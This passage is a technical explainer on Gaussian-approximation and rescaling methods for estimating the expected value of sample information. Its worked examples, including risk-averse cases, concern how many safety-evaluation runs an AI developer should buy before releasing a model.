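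Chávez and Henrion (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models*, derive the same kind of formula but describe the test by its "relative information multiple" $r$, the prior variance divided by the posterior variance. The variance of the posterior mean is then $(r-1)/r$ times the prior variance. For a test of $n$ runs, $r$ is $(n+n_0)/n_0$, so $(r-1)/r = v$. This version is convenient for an analyst who can say that a test would halve the variance but not how many observations that represents. They acknowledge that if the inputs are not normal, treating net benefit as normal is an extra assumption that is not strictly true.

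### The rescaling method

Jalal and Alarid-Escudero (2018), in *A Gaussian Approximation Approach for Value of Information Analysis*, proposed a method that doesn't require the prior to look normal. It starts from random draws from the actual prior and pulls every draw towards the mean until the draws have the spread that posterior means should have. For a release decision with one uncertain failure rate, the steps are:

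1. Draw a large number of failure rates $x$ from the prior, and find their mean $m$.
2. For a test of $n$ runs, compute $v = n/(n+n_0)$.
3. Replace each draw $x$ by $\sqrt v\,x + (1-\sqrt v)\,m$.
4. Treat each new value as a posterior mean. Take the value of the better action there, which is $NL$ times the distance below $\theta^*$, or zero if the value is above $\theta^*$.
5. Average over all the draws, and subtract the value of deciding now.

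If the prior were normal, the rescaled draws would have exactly the distribution of the posterior means. For other priors, they have the right mean and spread but keep the prior's shape. In example A with 300 runs, $\sqrt v$ is 0.866. A draw of 0.2% becomes 0.31%, which is below the break-even rate of 0.5%, so it adds to the value of the test. A draw of 0.45% becomes 0.52% and adds nothing, because 300 runs would not usually be enough to show that a model with a 0.45% failure rate should be released.

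When net benefit comes from a larger model, the analyst fits a regression that predicts net benefit from the uncertain inputs, then rescales each input with its own $n_0$ and uses the regression to predict net benefit from the rescaled inputs. Jalal and Alarid-Escudero published R code for this as *feralaes/VOI-Gaussian-Approximation*, which also handles studies that collect different numbers of observations on different inputs.

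A closely related method rescales draws of net benefit itself. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2016), in *Efficient Monte Carlo Estimation of the Expected Value of Sample Information*, estimate the spread of the posterior means from about 30 nested simulations instead of from $n_0$. They considered fitting a normal distribution with the right mean and variance but rejected it because the decision usually changes in the tails, so a curve that fits well in the middle can still give a poor EVSI.

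### A missing square root

Some descriptions of the rescaling method give the wrong factor. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (Kunst, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) includes step-by-step guides to four methods. The guide to this one multiplies each prior draw by $n/(n+n_0)$, without the square root, and gives the mean the remaining weight. The manuscript that a journal accepted in 2020 has the same factor.

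*Estimating the EVSI with Gaussian Approximations and Spline-Based Series Methods* (Li, Jalal and Heath, 2024) restates the 2018 method with the square root. Hawre Jalal also developed the original. The variance calculation above confirms the 2024 version, as does the work of Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, who multiply by the ratio of two standard deviations. The square root is easy to leave out because $n/(n+n_0)$ is the weight on the average of the new data. But the method rescales draws from the prior, which is less spread out than that average.

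Following the printed guide puts the rescaled draws too close to the mean, which can only lower the method's estimate of EVSI. When the two actions are tied, the wrong factor multiplies the estimate by $\sqrt v$. This lowers it by 29% for a test as informative as the prior, and by 68% for one with a ninth as many runs. In example A, the wrong factor gives an EVSI of 190,400 dollars for 200 runs, the correct factor gives 537,100, and the exact value is 551,800.

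Using the wrong factor in A can also make the test too large. At 500 dollars a run, an analyst who makes this error would choose about 640 runs instead of the optimal 415, because the error makes a test of moderate size look so uninformative that many more runs seem worth buying.

### Finding the prior effective sample size

When the prior is not a beta distribution, the analyst can find $n_0$ by working backwards from the variance formulas. Li, Jalal and Heath (2025), in *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation*, give two versions:

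$$n_0 = n\left(\frac{V}{\text{Var(posterior mean)}}-1\right) = n\left(\frac{\text{Var}(\bar x)}{V}-1\right).$$

The second version is the quickest. The analyst simulates many tests, records a summary statistic for each, such as the average result, and compares the variance of that statistic with the prior variance. But the statistic must be on the same scale as the unknown quantity, and a poorly chosen one gives the wrong answer.

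Nested sampling uses the first version. For each simulated test, the analyst draws a large sample from the posterior distribution and takes its mean. The analyst then computes the variance of these means across all the tests. This method is reliable but slow, and it requires much of the computation that the approximation was supposed to avoid.

Li and colleagues propose a regression method that estimates the posterior means with less computation. The analyst draws a value of the unknown from the prior, simulates a test from it, and repeats this many times (100,000 in their trials). The analyst then fits a flexible regression that predicts the unknown from the test's summary statistic. Because a regression estimates the average of one quantity given another, the fitted values approximate the posterior means, and the variance of the fitted values goes into the formula.

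Li and colleagues tried all three approaches on seven combinations of prior and data. For a Beta(4, 6) prior and 20 pass-or-fail observations, where the true $n_0$ is 10, all three estimates were within 0.05 of it. For exponentially distributed waiting times, one possible model of the hours an agent runs before failing, the true value was 20, but the summary-statistic method gave 24.2 and the regression gave 20.9. In a harder waiting-time case with no exact answer, the regression and nested sampling both gave about 4.9, while the summary-statistic method gave 7.3. Nested sampling took 285 minutes for that case, and the regression took less than a second.

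An error of this kind has a moderate effect on EVSI. If the developer in example A put $n_0$ at 120 instead of 100, the rescaling method's EVSI for 300 runs would fall by about 8%, from 670,100 to 613,200 dollars.

One value of $n_0$ is enough for every test size, so changing $n$ changes only $v$. The analyst can keep the same prior draws, multiply their distances from the mean by the new $\sqrt v$, and average again. This takes a moment even for a thousand candidate sizes, whereas nested simulation would need new data sets and new posteriors for each size.

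This shortcut is exact for the spread when the posterior mean is a weighted average with fixed $n_0$, as it is for a beta prior and pass-or-fail runs. It can fail when the prior is concentrated on a few values. For example, the developer in the first worked example thinks the failure rate is either 1% (with probability 70%) or 5%. The variance formula gives an $n_0$ of 63 for a test of one run but only 43 for a test of 100 runs, and $n_0$ approaches zero as the test grows, because a long test distinguishes between two rates much faster than the weighted average would suggest. A developer with such a prior should estimate $n_0$ at a test size close to the one it is considering, or use the exact sum, which is easy to compute for two rates.

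### Both methods in examples A and B

In example A, the developer holds back by default, the break-even failure rate is 0.5%, and the prior mean is 1%:

| Runs | Exact EVSI | Closed-form normal | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 976,400 | 273,500 |
| 200 | 551,800 | 1,322,900 | 537,100 |
| 300 | 620,300 | 1,486,200 | 670,100 |
| 500 | 781,200 | 1,643,700 | 801,500 |
| 1,000 | 920,300 | 1,782,200 | 919,200 |
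| Perfect information | 1,057,700 | 1,943,000 | 1,057,700 |

In example B, the developer releases by default and the break-even rate is 5%:

| Runs | Exact EVSI | Closed-form normal | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,700 | 0 | 7,200 |
| 200 | 19,000 | 1 | 18,700 |
| 300 | 26,900 | 3 | 26,700 |
| 500 | 36,200 | 9 | 36,100 |
| 1,000 | 46,000 | 23 | 46,000 |
| Perfect information | 59,200 | 59 | 59,200 |

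(All values are in dollars. Those above 1,000 are to the nearest hundred.)

The closed form is badly wrong in both examples, and in opposite directions. In A, its estimate for 300 runs is more than twice their true EVSI and exceeds the true value of perfect information. In B, its estimate for 300 runs is about $3, when they are worth $26,900. This is shape error, which comes from treating a skewed or discrete distribution as normal. The Beta(1, 99) prior is very skewed, with its peak at zero and a long right tail.

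A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts 16% of its probability on failure rates below zero. In A, releasing a model that never failed would be worth 5 million dollars, the most any model could be worth. Under the normal prior, however, the average gain in the cases where release is right is 6.3 million dollars, because it includes negative failure rates. These impossible rates account for 82% of the closed-form value of perfect information.

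In B, the break-even rate is about four standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution gives roughly a 1 in 37,000 chance of a failure rate that high, while the actual prior gives 1 in 160. All of B's EVSI comes from that small chance, so the normal approximation removes nearly all of the EVSI. A developer that relied on the closed form would conclude that a safety test was pointless for the kind of model it was about to release.

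The rescaling method does much better because its draws keep the prior's long tail and never go below zero. In B it is within 7% of the exact value at 100 runs and within 1% at 300. It is less accurate for small tests in A. The lowest posterior mean that a test of $n$ runs can produce is $(1-v)m$, which occurs when there are no failures, but the lowest rescaled draws are near $(1-\sqrt v)m$. For 100 runs these limits are 0.5% and 0.29%, so some rescaled draws fall below the break-even rate even though no test result could put the posterior mean there. As a result, the method assigns some value to a test of only 34 runs, when the smallest useful test is actually 101 runs.

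The rescaling method also smooths out the bends in A's exact curve, so its values are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The error is 8% at 300 runs, under 3% at 500, and about 0.1% at 1,000.

### What the errors do to the choice of test

A developer mostly wants to know how many runs to buy, and here the closed form does less damage than its values suggest. At 500 dollars a run in example A, the three calculations lead to these choices:

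| Method | Best number of runs | ENBS according to the method | True ENBS of that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 415 | 555,500 | 555,500 |
| Closed-form normal | 509 | 1,393,800 | 535,000 |
| Rescaling | 460 | 552,900 | 547,800 |

Using the closed form costs the developer about 20,500 dollars, less than 4% of the net value available, and rescaling costs about 7,700. The closed form costs so little because, from 300 runs on, it overstates EVSI by roughly the same amount at every size, about 825,000 to 885,000 dollars, and adding a constant to a curve doesn't move its peak. ENBS is also fairly flat near the top, so missing the peak by 50 or 100 runs isn't expensive.

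Adding a constant does matter when the developer is deciding whether to test at all. At 3,000 dollars a run, the right choice in A is to buy no runs. The closed form gives an optimal size of 161 runs, which would cost 483,000 dollars for a test whose true value is about 445,000 dollars. Under the rescaling method, the ENBS is negative at every size, which correctly leads to no test.

The closed form also overvalues very small tests. It puts the value of ten runs in A at about 58,000 dollars, although a test of that size is certain to be useless. A developer with a budget for only ten runs would therefore buy them by mistake.

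In B, at 20 dollars a run, rescaling gives a best size of about 710 runs, compared with 700 from the exact sum. Under the closed form, even perfect information is worth only 59 dollars, less than the cost of three runs, so a developer who relied on it would skip the test and give up about 27,500 dollars of expected net benefit.

### Why a larger test does not remove the error

The closed form needs the posterior means to be normally distributed before the test, when the true failure rate is still unknown. A larger test doesn't make them so. The central limit theorem covers only the average of many independent runs, which is close to normal around the true rate whatever the distribution of a single run.

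Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio illustrate this with a new drug whose cure rate is equally likely to be any value from zero to one. In a trial of $N$ patients, every number of cures from zero to $N$ is then equally likely. The posterior means are evenly spaced and equally probable, so their distribution is flat, like the prior, at every trial size. With unlimited data, the posterior mean would equal the true rate, so its distribution before the trial would be the prior.

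The same thing happens in A and B. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and a normal distribution has a skewness of zero. The posterior mean has a skewness of 2.06 for a test of 100 runs and 1.96 for 300 runs, and this approaches the prior's skewness of 1.94 as $n$ grows. The closed-form EVSI therefore approaches the wrong limits, 1,943,000 dollars in A and 59 dollars in B. The rescaling method avoids this problem because its factor $\sqrt v$ approaches one, so the rescaled draws approach the original prior draws and its EVSI approaches the true value of perfect information.

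The closed form is more accurate when the prior is less skewed. Kunst and colleagues warn that the rescaling method can be inaccurate when $n_0$ is small. For the closed form, even a large $n_0$ does not ensure accuracy if failures are rare, because the skewness of a beta prior with a low mean is roughly $2/\sqrt\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the number of failures that the prior represents, not the number of runs. The skewness is near 2 for a prior equivalent to 100 runs with one failure, and about 0.4 for a prior equivalent to 2,500 runs with 25 failures. With the second prior, if the break-even rate is again half a standard deviation below the mean, the closed form overstates the value of perfect information by about 7%, compared with 84% in A.

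The error also depends on where the break-even rate lies. Here are 300 runs with the Beta(1, 99) prior of A and B, and only the benefit per use changed:

| Benefit per use (dollars) | Break-even rate | Exact EVSI | Closed-form normal | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5% | 620,300 | 1,486,200 | 670,100 |
| 1.00 | 1% | 3,148,200 | 3,420,600 | 3,169,900 |
| 2.00 | 2% | 977,700 | 515,200 | 980,700 |
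| 5.00 | 5% | 26,900 | 3 | 26,700 |

At a benefit of one dollar, the two actions are tied, and the closed form is only 9% too high despite the skewed prior. With a tie, EVSI depends mainly on the overall spread of the posterior means, which the formula gets right. As the break-even rate moves away from the prior mean, EVSI depends more on one tail of their distribution. At two dollars, the closed form underestimates EVSI by almost half.

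The closed form worked well when Lee and colleagues valued perfect information for a choice between three inhaler treatments, using a trial of 449 patients with chronic lung disease. At one common valuation of health, their formula gave 1,019 dollars, and resampling the patients' data gave 976, with a standard error of 61. The uncertainty was about averages over roughly 150 patients in each group, which the central limit theorem makes close to normal. Lee and colleagues say that when the uncertainty comes from a decision model instead, analysts need to check whether normality is reasonable. A developer whose prior rests on one or two known failures needs to make the same check, however many runs it plans.

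## When losses are not proportional to the failure rate

The calculations so far assumed that net benefit falls linearly as the failure rate rises. When the relationship is nonlinear, the mean failure rate is no longer enough for the developer's decision, and the Gaussian shortcuts have a second kind of error.

### Where curvature comes from

The case that looks most likely to break the straight line, a single possible catastrophe, doesn't. Let $p$ be the probability that a release leads to a catastrophe, and let $u_r$ and $u_c$ be the developer's utilities if the release goes well and if the catastrophe happens. The expected utility of releasing is

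$$(1-p)\,u_r + p\,u_c = u_r - p\,(u_r-u_c),$$

which is a straight line in $p$ whatever the attitude to risk. A developer that dreads the catastrophe will put $u_c$ very low, which makes the line steeper and the break-even probability smaller. It can still decide from the mean of $p$ alone, and the earlier formulas apply with utilities in place of dollars.

Expected loss is not proportional to the failure rate if the tests measure a rate per use, $\theta$, and the catastrophe happens at the first failure. The chance of at least one failure in $N$ uses is about $1-e^{-N\theta}$. With ten million uses, a rate of one in ten million gives a 63% chance of catastrophe and a rate of one in a million makes it almost certain, so further increases hardly matter. Losses also level off when bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, or when the developer withdraws the model after a certain number of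 failures. In all these cases, net benefit is a convex function of the failure rate, falling steeply at first and then levelling off.

Losses can also grow faster than the failure rate. Ten failures in a month might be a nuisance, while a thousand might overwhelm the people who repair the damage. One agent's mistake might also become another agent's input, causing more failures. Net benefit is then concave in the failure rate, falling faster as the rate rises.

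Risk aversion has the same effect when many failures add up. Suppose the number of failures $K$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N\theta$, so that the payoff from release is $Nb-LK$. Exponential utility, $u(x)=-e^{-x/R}$, is a standard model of risk aversion in which $R$ is the risk tolerance, and a smaller $R$ means more aversion. Averaging over $K$ gives

$$E[u \mid \theta] = -\exp\!\left(-\frac{Nb}{R} + N\theta\,\big(e^{L/R}-1\big)\right).$$

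Expected disutility therefore grows exponentially in the failure rate.

### Curvature error

Let $g(\theta)$ be the incremental net benefit when the failure rate is $\theta$. After a test with results $X$, the developer should release if $E[g(\theta)\mid X]$ is positive. Calculating $g(E[\theta\mid X])$ instead, the net benefit at the average failure rate, gives the same value if $g$ is a straight line but generally not otherwise. This difference causes curvature error.

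Here is a third running example, with accelerating harm. Example C has the Beta(1, 99) prior and the five million dollars of total benefit from example A. Its total loss is also ten million dollars at a failure rate of 1%, but the loss grows with the square of the rate:

$$g(\theta) = 5{,}000{,}000 - 10^{11}\,\theta^2.$$

If the developer knew that the failure rate was 1%, releasing would lose $5 million. Under the prior, where 1% is only the mean, releasing loses $14.8 million on average, because high failure rates cost more than low ones save. When losses are nonlinear, uncertainty about the rate therefore affects the release decision as well as the value of a test. Kunst and colleagues similarly note that with a nonlinear model, an analyst needs simulation just to find the expected net benefit of each option.

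The minimum useful test size changes too. After $n$ clean runs, the mean of $\theta^2$ is $2/[(100+n)(101+n)]$, and release first becomes worthwhile at 100 clean runs. A developer that instead squared the posterior mean would get $1/(100+n)^2$, about half the correct value, and would conclude that 42 clean runs were enough.

### Two versions of the rescaling method

For a curved function, "rescaling" can mean two different calculations. Both use the factor $\sqrt v$, with $v=n/(n+n_0)$.

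The plug-in version rescales each draw of $\theta$ and then applies $g$. Li and colleagues describe the original method this way and explain that it is biased because it uses only the posterior mean of $\theta$. The term-wise version uses regression to fit $g$ as a weighted sum of simple curves called basis functions. It evaluates each basis function at the original draws, shrinks the values towards their mean by a factor of $\sqrt v$, and adds them up using the fitted weights.

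Published software uses the term-wise version. The description of *feralaes/VOI-Gaussian-Approximation*, the original code release, mentions a calculation for each basis function. The dampack package for the statistical language R does the same in *R/evsi.R*, and *predict_ga* (2024), the manual page for the function concerned, still describes it this way. With one unknown, the basis functions all shrink by the same factor, so the calculation amounts to rescaling the fitted net benefit itself:

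$$\sqrt v\,g(\theta) + (1-\sqrt v)\,E[g(\theta)].$$

An example from Li and colleagues shows how much the versions can differ. The incremental net benefit is $-1000+5000\theta^2$, and $\theta$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/5. This $\theta$ can be negative, so it isn't a failure rate. Each observation is normal around $\theta$ with variance 1, so $n_0 = 5$. The prior mean of $\theta^2$ is 1/5, so the two actions have equal expected net benefit before the test.

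The posterior mean of $\theta$ has variance $v/5$, so we can write it as $Z\sqrt{v/5}$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The posterior variance is $(1-v)/5$. Adding the square of the mean to the variance gives the posterior mean of $\theta^2$, and the expected net benefit after the test is

$$-1000 + 5000\left(\frac{vZ^2}{5}+\frac{1-v}{5}\right) = 1000\,v\,(Z^2-1).$$

The average of the positive part of $Z^2-1$ is $2\varphi(1)$, or 0.484. The exact EVSI is therefore about $484v$.

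In the term-wise version, net benefit is $1000\sqrt v\,(Z^2-1)$ and EVSI is $484\sqrt v$. In the plug-in version, net benefit is $1000(vZ^2-1)$, which omits the posterior variance. Its EVSI is

$$2000\left[\sqrt v\,\varphi(1/\sqrt v) - (1-v)\,\Phi(-1/\sqrt v)\right].$$

| Observations | Exact EVSI | Term-wise | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 242 | 342 | 129 |
| 10 | 323 | 395 | 234 |
| 30 | 415 | 448 | 372 |
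| 100 | 461 | 472 | 446 |
| Perfect information | 484 | 484 | 484 |

The prior and the data are both normal here, so none of this is shape error. The term-wise version is too high because it assumes the test is as informative about $\theta^2$ as about $\theta$. With normal data, a test that gives the posterior mean of $\theta$ a spread of $\sqrt v$ times the prior spread of $\theta$ gives the posterior mean of $\theta^2$ a spread of only $v$ times the prior spread of $\theta^2$. Cubic and higher components have even smaller factors of $v^{3/2}$, $v^2$ and so on. The plug-in version is too low here because it ignores the uncertainty that remains after the test, which raises average net benefit because net benefit is convex.

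In simulations, Li and colleagues found that the conventional method overestimates EVSI for this function. This result fits the term-wise formula, although their text describes the plug-in version. An analyst who wants to know whether an existing estimate is too high or too low therefore has to check the code.

### Total value and the value of more testing

All three curves approach the same ceiling, because $v$ approaches 1 as the test grows and both versions then reproduce $g(\theta)$. A version that overestimates the value at some test size therefore underestimates the remaining gain from a larger test, and vice versa. At 100 observations, the true remaining gain is 23, but the term-wise version gives 12 and the plug-in version gives 38.

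These remaining gains determine the recommended test size. The exact curve has a slope of $484n_0/(n+n_0)^2$, and the optimal test size is where this slope equals the cost of one observation. If each observation costs about 0.22, the optimal size is 100 observations. Near the ceiling, the term-wise curve has about half the true slope and the plug-in curve about 1.66 times. At the same cost, using the term-wise curve gives a test size of about 71 observations, and using the plug-in curve gives about 129.

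The term-wise method thus overstates the value of testing but leads to a smaller test. A developer could conclude from the term-wise total that its evaluation programme was extremely valuable and still stop testing too early.

Li, Jalal and Heath (2024) warn in the journal version of their preprint, *Accurate EVSI Estimation for Nonlinear Models Using the Gaussian Approximation Method*, that the bias can lead to suboptimal study designs. In this example the loss is small. The best test has an ENBS of about 439, and choosing 71 observations lowers the ENBS by 2.4, while choosing 129 lowers it by 1.4. The loss could be larger if the analyst used the slopes to divide a fixed budget among several tests or to decide whether to extend a finished test.

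### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

The shared ceiling holds in general, provided that a large enough test would reveal $\theta$. So a version that overestimates the value of testing at one test size must underestimate the total gain from all further testing. The ceiling doesn't determine the slope at every point or which version will be too high.

To see how the signs depend on the starting position, keep the normal prior and change the constant in the net benefit function. These are the values of ten observations:

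| Net benefit | Choice without a test | Exact EVSI | Term-wise | Plug-in | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-2000+5000\theta^2$ | Hold back | 127 | 184 | 95 | 258 |
| $-1000+5000\theta^2$ | Tie | 323 | 395 | 234 | 484 |
| $-500+5000\theta^2$ | Release | 43 | 101 | 214 | 179 |

The term-wise version overestimates the EVSI in every row. For this prior and any constant, its EVSI is the exact formula with $\sqrt v$ in place of $v$, so it always overstates how informative the test is. In the first row, it still gives an optimum of about 71 observations when the exact optimum is 100.

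The plug-in version's error changes sign. In the last row, its estimate is five times the true value and exceeds the value of perfect information, which is the ceiling for any test. Its curve peaks at 242 with five observations and then declines towards that ceiling. An analyst relying on it would therefore choose a test of five observations, which is too small for any result to change the decision.

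At each test size, the plug-in version shifts the value of releasing by a fixed amount, and the shift is downwards when net benefit is convex. If a developer holds back by default, this moves the value of releasing further below break-even, so the test seems less useful. If a developer releases by default, it moves the value closer to break-even, so the test seems more useful.

A concave function needs no separate calculation if it is one of these functions with the sign reversed. Reversing the sign swaps "release" and "hold back" but leaves every EVSI in the table unchanged. So with accelerating harm, the plug-in version tends to overvalue testing for a developer that holds back by default and undervalue it for one that releases by default.

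This symmetry holds only if the analyst calculates both terms of the EVSI formula in the same way. Li and colleagues do so, subtracting the larger of the average approximate net benefits. An analyst who subtracted the true value of deciding now would get an EVSI of nearly 570 for the plug-in version of the reversed tied case, above the ceiling of 484. In the table's last row, the same mistake would give −119, although EVSI cannot be negative.

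Example C is a harder test because its prior is skewed. The plug-in column below uses exact posterior means, so its only error is curvature error. The term-wise column rescales net benefit using the actual prior.

| Runs | Exact EVSI | Term-wise | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12,400 | 0 | 1,243,700 |
| 300 | 1,166,800 | 670,900 | 1,553,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,594,400 | 1,400,500 | 1,739,000 |
| Perfect information | 1,823,900 | 1,823,900 | 1,823,900 |

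(All values are in dollars, to the nearest hundred.)

The plug-in version is too high, as expected for a cautious developer facing accelerating harm, and at 100 runs it is about a hundred times too high. The term-wise version, however, is now too low. It pulls every draw towards the average net benefit of −14.8 million dollars, which is so low largely because of a small chance of very high failure rates. A few hundred passes would almost rule out those rates, so the real posterior mean for a good model rises above that average much sooner than the rescaled draws do. The finding that the term-wise version is too high therefore applies to the normal example and isn't a general rule.

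The difference between total and additional value matters more here. Suppose the developer has planned 300 runs at 500 dollars each and is considering 1,000 instead. The extra 700 runs cost 350,000 dollars, and their true value is about 427,700. The plug-in estimate of their value is 185,900 dollars, so the developer would not add them, even though the plug-in version overstates the total value of both tests. With the term-wise estimate of 729,600 dollars, the developer would correctly choose 1,000 runs over 300.

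### A second-order correction

Li and colleagues correct the plug-in version with a Taylor series. Let $m$ be the posterior mean of $\theta$. Near $m$,

$$g(\theta) \approx g(m) + g'(m)(\theta-m) + \tfrac12 g''(m)(\theta-m)^2.$$

Averaging over the posterior removes the middle term, because the average of $\theta-m$ is zero, and turns the squared distance into the posterior variance:

$$E[g(\theta)\mid X] \approx g(m) + \tfrac12\,\text{Var}(\theta\mid X)\,g''(m).$$

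The correction is half the posterior variance times the second derivative of the value of release with respect to the failure rate. It is negative when harm accelerates as the failure rate rises, so remaining uncertainty makes release less attractive. It is positive when losses level off.

The posterior variance follows from the law of total variance. The prior variance is $\sigma^2/n_0$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single observation, and it equals the average posterior variance plus the variance of the posterior mean. The latter is $v\sigma^2/n_0$, so with normal data

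$$\text{Var}(\theta\mid X) = \frac{(1-v)\,\sigma^2}{n_0} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_0+n}.$$

In the normal example, $g''$ is 10,000 and the correction is $1000(1-v)$, which is exactly the amount the plug-in version omitted. The corrected EVSI is $484v$ at every test size, because a quadratic function has no higher-order terms.

The preprint gives the posterior variance as $v\sigma^2/n_0$, but it should be $(1-v)\sigma^2/n_0$, since the printed formula would make the developer less certain as the test grew. The variances in Li and colleagues' 2025 paper on effective sample size also lead to $(1-v)\sigma^2/n_0$. An analyst who used the printed formula would get an EVSI of 119 for ten observations and 6 for a hundred, instead of 323 and 461. The corrected curves in the preprint match the exact ones, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

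For data that aren't normal, the posterior variance depends on the results. Li and colleagues approximate it by the reciprocal of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish between nearby values of $\theta$. They then multiply all the estimates by one constant so that their average matches the law of total variance. The printed formula for that constant contains a second error, because it averages the information where it should average the reciprocal.

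A developer with a beta prior and pass-or-fail runs does not need the Fisher information, because the posterior variance is exactly $m(1-m)/(n_0+n+1)$. In example C, adding this to $m^2$ gives the exact mean of $\theta^2$ after every possible result, which reproduces the table's exact column.

For other functions the correction is only approximate. Li and colleagues advise against adding higher-order terms, which shrink quickly as the test grows and require derivatives that a fitted curve estimates poorly. The correction also requires $g$ to be smooth over the range the posterior covers. If losses rise linearly up to a cap, the second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so the formula adds nothing even when the posterior covers both sides and the true correction is large.

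The voi package for R avoids plugging in. It simulates test data from each prior draw and, by default, fits a regression that predicts net benefit from a summary of those data (*R/evsi.R*). The fitted values estimate $E[g(\theta)\mid X]$ directly, whatever the shape of $g$, as long as the regression fits well. This is slower because the package repeats the calculation for each test size.

### Risk aversion

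For a risk-averse developer, the gain in expected utility from a test isn't an amount of money. The usual solution is to define the value of the test as a maximum buying price, the largest amount $P$ that the developer could pay for the results and be no worse off in expected utility:

$$E_X\Big[\max_a E\big[u(\text{payoff}_a-P)\mid X\big]\Big] = \max_a E\big[u(\text{payoff}_a)\big].$$

If the decision maker is risk neutral, $P$ is the ordinary EVSI. With exponential utility, paying $P$ multiplies expected disutility by $e^{P/R}$, so $P = R\ln(D_0/D_1)$, where $D_0$ is the expected disutility of deciding now and $D_1$ is the expected disutility with free test results.

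Risk aversion does not always raise this price, even though information reduces risk. Hilton's *The Determinants of Information Value* (1981) found that the decision-maker's characteristics have no consistent effect in either direction. Later work showed that the effect depends heavily on the default choice. Mehrez's *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (1985) proved that, for a class of projects that are unprofitable on average, a risk-neutral decision-maker will pay at least as much for perfect information as a risk-averse one. Someone who would otherwise reject the project faces no risk from it, so buying information puts money at risk for the chance to take the project on.

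*Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* compares two investors with different degrees of risk aversion. If both would reject the investment without information, the more risk-averse investor values information less, whether it is perfect or partial (only narrowing the range of outcomes). If both would accept or are indifferent, the more risk-averse investor values perfect information more, but this need not hold for partial information. Since real tests give only partial information, a developer that releases by default can't assume that being more risk-averse makes its evaluation worth more.

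Risk aversion can raise the value of information. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) gives the example of an oil company considering whether to drill a well. The company expects the well to be worth $10 million, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is twice that amount. It has a risk tolerance of $100 million and would drill without further information. Risk aversion raises the value of perfect information from $3.96 million to $4.90 million. It also raises the value of a seismic survey, whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's value, from $0.84 million to $1.26 million. The survey costs $2 million, so the company shouldn't buy it whether or not it is risk-averse.

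Bickel also compares imperfect tests with perfect information. In the normal model, the correlation $\rho$ between the test result and the true value equals $\sqrt v$. A risk-neutral decision-maker who is indifferent between the actions values a test at $\rho$ times the value of perfect information. The share is always below $\rho$ if the decision-maker is risk-averse or isn't indifferent. A survey with a correlation of 0.5 was worth 21% as much as perfect information to a risk-neutral company and 26% as much to the risk-averse one.

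Medical testing has a similar split. Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues show in *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests* that, before the result is known, risk aversion makes a test more valuable when the disease is rare and less valuable when it is common. A patient who probably doesn't have the disease would normally go untreated and risk being wrong, as a developer does when it releases by default.

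The release examples can be worked out exactly. If the developer in examples A and B has a risk tolerance of 50 million dollars and loses 100 dollars per failure over ten million uses, the formula for Poisson failures makes expected disutility proportional to $e^{20\theta}$. At this volume, nearly all the risk comes from uncertainty about the failure rate $\theta$ rather than chance variation in the number of failures.

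| Maximum price (dollars) | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| A: 300 runs | 620,300 | 593,400 |
| A: perfect information | 1,057,700 | 1,032,600 |
| B: 300 runs | 26,900 | 84,000 |
| B: perfect information | 59,200 | 158,800 |

Risk aversion lowers the value of 300 runs by about 4% in A, where the developer holds back by default, but triples it in B, where the developer releases by default. The value rises in B because the test can prevent large losses, and a risk-averse developer gives those losses extra weight. A risk-neutral calculation could therefore badly undervalue testing a model that the developer already expects to release.

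The effect reverses if the developer in B is cautious enough. With a risk tolerance below about 8 million dollars, it would not release the model untested, even though releasing is worth 40 million dollars on average. Further risk aversion then lowers the maximum it would pay for perfect information.

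## Simulation experiments on the approximation's accuracy

The errors described so far come from formulas and small examples. Researchers have also tested the rescaling method on complete decision models, comparing its results with an exact answer or with nested simulation, which is slow but reliable. All of these experiments come from health economics, so the decision is which treatment or screening programme to fund, and the observations are patients rather than evaluation runs.

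### The three-state model

Jalal and Alarid-Escudero tested their method on a model of a hypothetical genetic disorder that can lead to permanent disability. It is a Markov model, which moves a simulated group of patients between health states, in this case three, with set probabilities at each step. The funder chooses between two new treatments and standard care. The model has 15 inputs, of which four are uncertain, and a separate study could measure each of these:

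| Uncertain input | Prior | Prior mean | Prior skewness | Data from each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits, first treatment | Gamma(10, 10) | 1 | 0.63 | A count |
| Hospital visits, second treatment | Gamma(20, 10) | 2 | 0.45 | A count |
| Failure probability, first treatment | Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 0.83 | Pass or fail |
| Failure probability, second treatment | Beta(3, 7) | 30% | 0.48 | Pass or fail |

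Jalal and Alarid-Escudero ran nested simulations for studies of 5, 10, 50 and 100 patients. The prior effective sample size is ten in every case, so the studies range from half the prior's weight to ten times it. In examples A and B, where the prior is equivalent to 100 runs, tests in the same proportion to the prior would have 50 to 1,000 runs.

According to Li and colleagues, the 2018 paper showed that rescaled draws approximate the distribution of posterior means well for most common combinations of prior and data. They also cite its warning about curvature error. The four studies are a good test of this error because net benefit is linear in hospital visits but nonlinear in the failure probabilities.

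In 2024, Li and colleagues repeated the four studies at sample sizes from 5 to 100 patients in steps of 5, with 10,000 draws from the prior. They compared the conventional rescaling method, their own second-order correction and a regression method, and checked them against the 2018 nested simulations. For hospital visits, all the methods gave similar values. For the failure probabilities, the conventional method's estimates could be too high or too low. The corrected method agreed with regression and nested simulation for studies of more than 30 patients but was less accurate than regression for smaller studies.

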